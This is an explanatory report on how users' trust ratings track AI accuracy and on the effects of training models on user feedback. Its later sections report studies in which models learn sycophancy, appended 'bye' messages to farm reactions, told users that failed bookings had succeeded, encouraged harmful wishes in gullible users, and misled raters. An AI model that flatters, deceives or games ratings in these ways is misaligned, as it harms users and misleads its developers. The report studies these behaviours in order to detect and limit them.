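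In *Maintaining Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016), Xu and Dudek used such estimates to control the robot. When the program inferred that the operator had lost trust, the robot temporarily behaved more cautiously. They tested this with robots that surveyed terrain from the air and with a self-driving car, and found that this approach made the human-robot teams more efficient.

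Trust estimates are more useful to these robots than an end-of-day questionnaire would be to a developer, because each estimate applies to a particular moment and the robot can change what it is doing then. However, much of the information comes from operators taking over, which itself corrects specific behaviour. An operator may also take over from a robot that is performing well, for instance because they want it to go somewhere else.

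### When accuracy changes during use

The 2020 experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues tested whether people's trust reflects a change in accuracy that they have to notice for themselves. The 90 photos came in three rounds of 30, and the system made 18 errors in total for each group. For one group, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, so the rounds contained nine, six and three errors. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% for another group and stayed at 80% for a third.

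Half the participants marked each photo right or wrong, and the researchers told them their answers would go to the research team. The other half also corrected the boxes, but their corrections had no effect because the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. These participants believed that the detector learned from their corrections between rounds, and had to wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated.

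After each round, participants estimated the detector's accuracy. At the end, they rated how it had changed on a five-point scale and answered the trust statements. The researchers excluded four of the 157 participants because they had correctly judged less than 75% of either the detector's errors or its correct outputs. The table gives results for the remaining 153, with η² in brackets.

| Question | Effect of the change in accuracy | Effect of correcting boxes |
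|---|---|---|
| How accurate was the last round? | Errors in the estimates depended on the group and round (0.108) | Lower estimates (0.035) |
| How did the system change? | Very strong (0.405) | None detected |
| Three statements about trust | None detected | Lower trust (0.049) |
| Does it correctly use what you enter? | Moderate (0.080) | Asked only of people who corrected boxes |

The direct question about change was far more informative than the trust statements, even though it had only five possible answers and the trust score had 19 possible totals. What people were asked to judge mattered more than how much information the answers could in theory carry.

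Even answers to the direct question reflected improvement more clearly than decline. Average answers differed by 1.37 standard deviations between people who saw accuracy rise and those who saw it stay constant, but by only 0.50 between those who saw it stay constant and those who saw it fall, even though errors per round had tripled. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a developer would need about nine answers per group to detect the first difference and about 63 to detect the second. This is a weakness in a warning measure, which should preferably be more sensitive to decline than to improvement.

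The percentage estimates are harder to interpret. The researchers analysed how far each estimate was from the true accuracy. If estimates had followed accuracy point for point, this error would have been the same in every round for every group. The error varied, so people's estimates didn't track changes in accuracy exactly.

#### What the missing effect on trust means

The lack of an effect on trust does not prove that trust is unrelated to accuracy, because accuracy over the whole session was 80% for everyone. People who based their trust on all 90 photos would have had no reason to give different ratings, however carefully they had watched. The experiment tested whether trust reflects the direction of change or the most recent performance, and did not compare a good detector with a bad one.

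Second, the groups were fairly small: 153 people were divided among three patterns of accuracy, or about 51 in each. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations between any two of them. If trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point.

The result is still a warning for developers, who usually want to know how a system performs now. By the final round, one group's detector made three errors in 30 photos and another's made nine, but the groups' trust scores did not show which detector was more accurate.

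Marks on individual photos would have revealed the improvement. Even a participant who only just met the 75% standard, both for photos the system got right and for those it got wrong, would mark about 60% of photos as right in a round with 70% accuracy and 70% in a round with 90% accuracy. Marking mistakes would halve the apparent improvement, but it would still be visible with enough participants. The exclusion rule makes such marks look slightly better than they would in ordinary use, but it removed only 2.5% of participants, so almost everyone could do this easy task. Marking a chatbot's legal advice as right or wrong would be much harder.

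#### Why correcting errors lowered trust

People who corrected boxes trusted the detector less, whatever happened to its accuracy. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected them to trust it more if it then improved and less if it didn't. The researchers suggest that correcting an error makes it more memorable. Users can approve a correct photo in a moment but must delete or draw a box to fix a wrong one, so errors take up a larger share of the session than of the photos.

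But the people who corrected boxes also believed that the detector was learning, and they had to wait for its supposed updates. Either the belief or the wait could have affected their trust, and the experiment could not separate these effects from the effect of making corrections.

Responses to the fourth trust statement show that people can easily misjudge what happens to their feedback. Although the system had not used any of their input, people who saw accuracy rise agreed more that it had used their input correctly than people who saw accuracy stay constant. Agreement did not differ significantly between the rising and falling groups, perhaps because people in the falling group had made many corrections in the final round and remembered them.

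### When perceptions change and accuracy does not

In July 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues reported three experiments in which accuracy stayed at 80%. The first used the same photos and separated the two explanations. Some participants only marked photos right or wrong, while others also corrected boxes. Within each group, some believed the detector was learning from them and some did not.

The other two experiments used the text classifier that highlights the five words behind each decision. It judged whether short passages came from history or computer science textbooks, in three rounds of 15. One group gave the program no feedback, one corrected its decisions and rated the words, and one could also choose better words. The researchers had reversed what the program learned about three words to give it faults that people could correct, so that "hardware", for example, counted as a sign of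 history.

| Experiment | People | Perceived accuracy over time (η²) | Effect of giving more detailed feedback on perceived accuracy or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 107 | Fell (0.022) | Not significant |
| Passages in a fixed order | 144 | Rose (0.166) | Not significant |
| Passages in varying orders | 94 | Rose (0.045) | Not significant |

These changes in perceived accuracy would mislead a developer who used the estimates to monitor the program. It would seem to have become less accurate in the photo task and more accurate in the passage tasks, even though it still made one error in every five outputs. The rise was smaller when the order of the passages varied, so the fixed order may have contributed to it. But the participants also differed, as the first passage experiment recruited paid online workers and the second recruited university students.

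The evidence that correcting errors lowers trust is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports that correcting errors in the photo task lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved, but this describes the 2020 results. In the expanded experiment, neither effect was significant, and accuracy never changed. The difference in perceived accuracy had a reported p-value of 0.050, close to the usual threshold, so a real effect remains plausible.

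The new experiment reused data from the 2020 study for two of its four groups, so it was not an independent repeat either. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any of the measures. This is consistent with the idea that the corrections themselves matter, but the evidence for that idea now comes mainly from the original result.

Correcting boxes did significantly affect answers to one question, which asked how the detector had changed. People who had corrected boxes answered more negatively than those who had only marked photos (η² = 0.037), although the detector had not changed for either group. This bias was much smaller than the effect of real changes in 2020, but it could still mislead a developer who introduces a correction tool at the same time as an update, because the tool might make users report a decline that the update did not cause.

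Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the photo and passage tasks produced different results because feedback on the passages was more subjective. A face is either in the photo or not, so each correction reminds users that the program failed. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best identify a history textbook, so they may feel that they are teaching the program their own way of thinking, or may gradually come to accept its reasons. However, the passage program also displayed explanations, which the face detector did not, and no experiment varied subjectivity on its own, so this remains a hypothesis.

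A developer can account for such changes by keeping some users on the old version. If both groups use the same feedback tools for the same length of time, any general rise or fall in people's impressions should affect both, so a difference between the groups is more likely to come from the update.

### The effects of feedback and explanations on trust

The two studies in *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) provide better evidence that trust can follow accuracy even when users aren't told how accurate the system is. Participants imagined they had to sort their boss's emails about hockey and baseball. They reviewed a program's decisions on 20 emails and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would trust it to sort such emails correctly. In the first study, with 178 people, the program got 15 of the 20 right. In the second, with 180 people, a better-trained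 program got 18 of the same 20 right.

Average trust was 4.1 for the weaker program and 5.1 for the stronger one. The researchers ran the studies separately instead of assigning people to programs at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But they recruited people the same way, and the gap is about six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

A single rating was still weak evidence of which program a person had used. The ratings had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5, so if they roughly followed a bell curve, a random user of the stronger program would have reported more trust than a random user of the weaker one only about 67% of the time. A developer would need about 40 ratings per version to detect a gap this size reliably. If trust changes in proportion to accuracy, detecting an improvement of three percentage points instead of 15 would take about 1,000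 ratings per version.

Marking outputs is more efficient than collecting trust ratings, even for this purpose. To distinguish 75% accuracy from 90% with the same reliability, a developer needs about 97 randomly sampled, correctly marked emails per version. Five people could provide these by marking 20 different emails each, whereas trust ratings would require 40 people who each read 20 emails.

The studies also show how trust can change when accuracy does not. Within each study, the program made the same decisions for everyone, but some people saw the three words that had most influenced each decision. Some also gave feedback, by confirming or correcting the decision or by naming three words the program should use. The researchers applied none of this feedback until the study was over.

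With the weaker program, people who saw explanations reported less trust, apparently because the highlighted words exposed poor reasoning. Both kinds of feedback raised trust compared with no feedback, but people who suggested words also rated the program as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. A developer therefore could not use trust and perceived accuracy as substitutes for each other.

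With the stronger program, neither explanations nor feedback had a clear overall effect on trust, but the effect of each depended on the other. People trusted the program less when they had to suggest words without seeing the words it used than when they had neither explanations nor feedback.

The finding that feedback raises trust does not necessarily contradict the 2020 face-detector experiment, because the two experiments asked different questions. Honeycutt and colleagues asked how the system performs, while Smith-Renner and colleagues asked people to imagine using it in future. Those who gave feedback had been told that the program would learn from it later, so they had reason to expect improvement. The comparison groups also differed. Everyone in the face-detector experiment judged the photos, and the experiment tested whether also correcting them made a difference.

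Many people expected the program to improve even without feedback. With the weaker program, 53% of those who had given none thought it would now correctly sort an email it had earlier got wrong. Some said that such programs learn from their own mistakes. If trust includes this expectation, a high rating may partly reflect an improvement that will never happen.

Smith-Renner and colleagues later tested how much the feedback on the weaker program could improve it. The program had sorted 76.5% of 796 other emails correctly. Adding one participant's 20 labels to its training data raised this to 83.6% on average. Changing its word weights according to one participant's suggestions raised it to 86.2%.

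### Which questions carry a signal

In these experiments, the best way to measure present accuracy is to ask users whether a particular output is right. This requires users who can recognise an error, and outputs that the developer has chosen at random. To detect a change, asking directly whether the system has become better or worse is much more effective than asking about trust. This works best with a comparison group, because people who correct errors may report a decline that hasn't happened. Asking users to estimate accuracy as a percentage after each batch is less dependable, since the estimates rose or fell in all three experiments in which accuracy stayed constant.

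Users' ratings of general statements about trust differed between working and broken systems, and probably between systems with 75% and 90% accuracy. The ratings did not follow rises or falls in accuracy within a session, and they also changed with advertised accuracy, explanations and the opportunity to give feedback. Developers have a reason to investigate when trust falls, but they can't conclude from steady trust that the system is still working as well as before.

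Trust ratings are more useful when the developer already knows the system's accuracy from another source, because comparing the two can show whether users trust the system too much or too little. Lee and See describe both kinds of failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. To prevent such failures, a developer may need to change what users know about the system, even if its outputs stay the same.

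## What happens when a system is trained to raise its ratings

Trust and satisfaction can rise without any improvement in a system's accuracy. This is a nuisance for developers who only want to measure the system, but a bigger problem for those who train it to get higher ratings, because training reinforces whatever raises ratings.

### Quality and appeal

A simple model splits a rating, R, into three parts:

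R = Q + A + ε

Q is the quality the user can recognise, A is the answer's appeal (how pleasant it is to read), and ε is random noise that averages zero. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious gap in the budget and rates its answer from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Quality | Appeal | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the gap | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Praises the plan and barely mentions the gap | 3 | +2 | 5 |

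The worse reply gets the higher rating and, as with other biases, collecting more ratings doesn't help.

Training a system to raise its ratings mostly changes the qualities that raise them most easily. Suppose a small adjustment that makes a chatbot warmer raises its average rating by 0.3 points, and an adjustment of the same size that makes it more accurate raises the rating by 0.1. The policy gradient points in the direction that raises the rating fastest, so training changes warmth three times as much as accuracy, and the extra warmth accounts for 90% of the gain.

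This can happen even if ratings have followed quality closely in the past. If existing replies differ a lot in accuracy and only a little in flattery, the accurate ones will get the best ratings. Training then produces replies that are more flattering than any in the earlier data.

### Evidence that people reward flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the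 model to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

The table shows how answers differed between people who got agreeable replies and people who got critical ones in the two experiments Cheng and colleagues described in a 2025 preprint.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
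| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's capability and reliability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

In the imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to advice that most others would probably consider worse. People rated their trust in the model by judging whether it was dependable and capable, so flattery can raise scores that a developer might take as a sign of reliability.

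The experiment with real conflicts is harder to interpret. Nobody established who had been right, so some of the agreeable replies may have been fair. The critical model also had to treat people's behaviour as morally unacceptable, so a more balanced adviser might have lost less approval.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had chosen to rate. They used a classifier to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the chatbot's moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions for them, for example by scripting messages to a partner. For each of these risks, conversations classified as moderate or severe were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up.

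The pattern changed when conversations showed signs of actual harm that the user had noticed. The share of thumbs-up was well below average where people had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgements, often with regret. It was above average where they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it, and a rating can only reflect harm that the user knows about when giving it.

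These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe risk, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

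OpenAI trains its models with a mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

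OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes training the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it is unclear how much of the change those ratings caused.

Before the release, the update generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, including tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided to release the update because users had reacted positively.

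OpenAI's A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the fault because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people used the model. A flattering answer that earned a thumbs-up in training would probably earn another in the test, since neither separated quality from appeal. OpenAI needed a test in which pleasing the user did not improve the result.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates early. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B results were good. OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when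 using feedback.

### Training on heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effect of increasing the weight on user reactions in training. People who use Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the probability of a heart. They used it to train three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

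| Result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on experts' comparisons. If its scores work as they do in the standard method, a gap of 0.25 means experts would prefer the more helpful reply about 56% of the time, so the loss was modest.

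Han and colleagues had generally found that helpfulness and hearts were positively correlated, but the version with the most weight on hearts was the least helpful.

The increase in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers did not intend. People often give a heart at the end of a friendly chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even when the user gave no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

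The other visible change was a more cheerful tone. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

### Users who are easy to win over

A response that appeals to one user may put off another, and a model that can tell users apart can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They repeatedly trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations these users had rated especially high or low.

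In one task, the model had to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to respond badly if the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

In another task, users described harmful wishes, such as a desire to take drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from background information suggesting they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the explicit signs of gullibility.

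Such behaviour is hard to find with general tests. After training with 2% of users in the vulnerable group, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before. Reading random conversations might also miss it. In a sample of 100, a reviewer would see two vulnerable users on average and have a 13% chance of seeing none.

A language model provided all the user ratings in these experiments, so the results show what training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues argue that very few such users would be enough to have this effect.

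### Approval without correctness

People may also approve of a wrong answer because they cannot check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. They then gave people up to three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

After training, approval of the answers rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, but correctness barely improved. With a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after training, up from 46.7% before. Some answers supported a wrong choice with invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed all the tests the judges wrote.

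A later check of the code casts doubt on what caused this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. For 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The software had also shortened about a third of the programming problems.

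Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model because real people often lack time to check a long document.

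The original result is therefore weak evidence about training in which the model and the reward model have the information they need. It better fits the narrower case in which a rater cannot judge whether an answer is correct. Q then no longer includes correctness, and training can only reward answers for seeming right. Users often cannot judge correctness when they ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

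### Limiting the influence of ratings

Meta's results also support giving ratings a small weight in training. With a weight of 0.1, the model received 9.7% more hearts, lost little helpfulness and did not repeat its goodbyes, although safety violations rose slightly. Han and colleagues recommend combining user reactions with other rewards and trying several weights.

In the business-plan example, suppose the developer has experts who measure quality accurately, and adds the user's rating, multiplied by a weight, to the experts' score. With a weight of 1, the honest reply gets 5 + 4 = 9 and the flattering one gets 3 + 5 = 8, so training favours the honest reply. But if training produces an even more flattering reply, with a quality of 3 and a rating of 7, its total is 10, which is higher than the honest reply's. With a weight of 0.5, the honest reply would still score higher, by 7 to 6.5.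 A weight that is safe at the start of training may therefore need to be lowered later.

Developers can also limit how far training moves a model from its starting point, commonly by subtracting a penalty of strength β from the reward. If π₀(y) is the original probability of reply y and R(y) is its reward, the best new probability is proportional to π₀(y)e^(R(y)/β). Suppose the chatbot originally gives the honest reply 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%.

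| Penalty | Flattering replies | Average rating | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Strong (β = 1) | 23% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Weak (β = 0.2) | 94% | 4.9 | 3.1 |

The penalty slows the shift towards flattery but does not reverse it. Han and colleagues used such a penalty and still saw reward hacking at the higher weight. They suggest that future work reward predicted hearts only when a reply has a high helpfulness score. In the example, a minimum quality of 4 would rule out the flattering reply, whatever its rating.

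These methods depend on the other rewards detecting the fault. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to elicit the risky behaviour they had studied. Selecting replies this way did not substantially change the share that were risky, so a general reward for good answers may not be enough to counteract a specific problem.

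Williams and colleagues had mixed results with two other safeguards. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. But in the booking task, the model stopped claiming false successes and began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

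### Using ratings to predict reactions and find problems

Ratings can also be useful without serving as a reward. Han and colleagues had their reward model score replies from ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained directly on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts in A/B tests, so the model predicts hearts well, though hearts may be a poor measure of quality. A developer can use such predictions to stop a release that users would probably like less. Han and colleagues advise combining them with checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

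Low ratings can help reviewers decide which conversations to read. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reviewer can find the fault and write a correction or a new test, so that training targets the fault instead of the rating. But since risky conversations with Claude got more thumbs-up than average, reviewers also need to sample positively rated and unrated conversations.

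Developers can also look for sycophancy directly. In a 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic set aside user satisfaction and used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. At Meta, relationship support was among the uses where training on hearts raised approval most, so high ratings for relationship conversations especially need an independent check.
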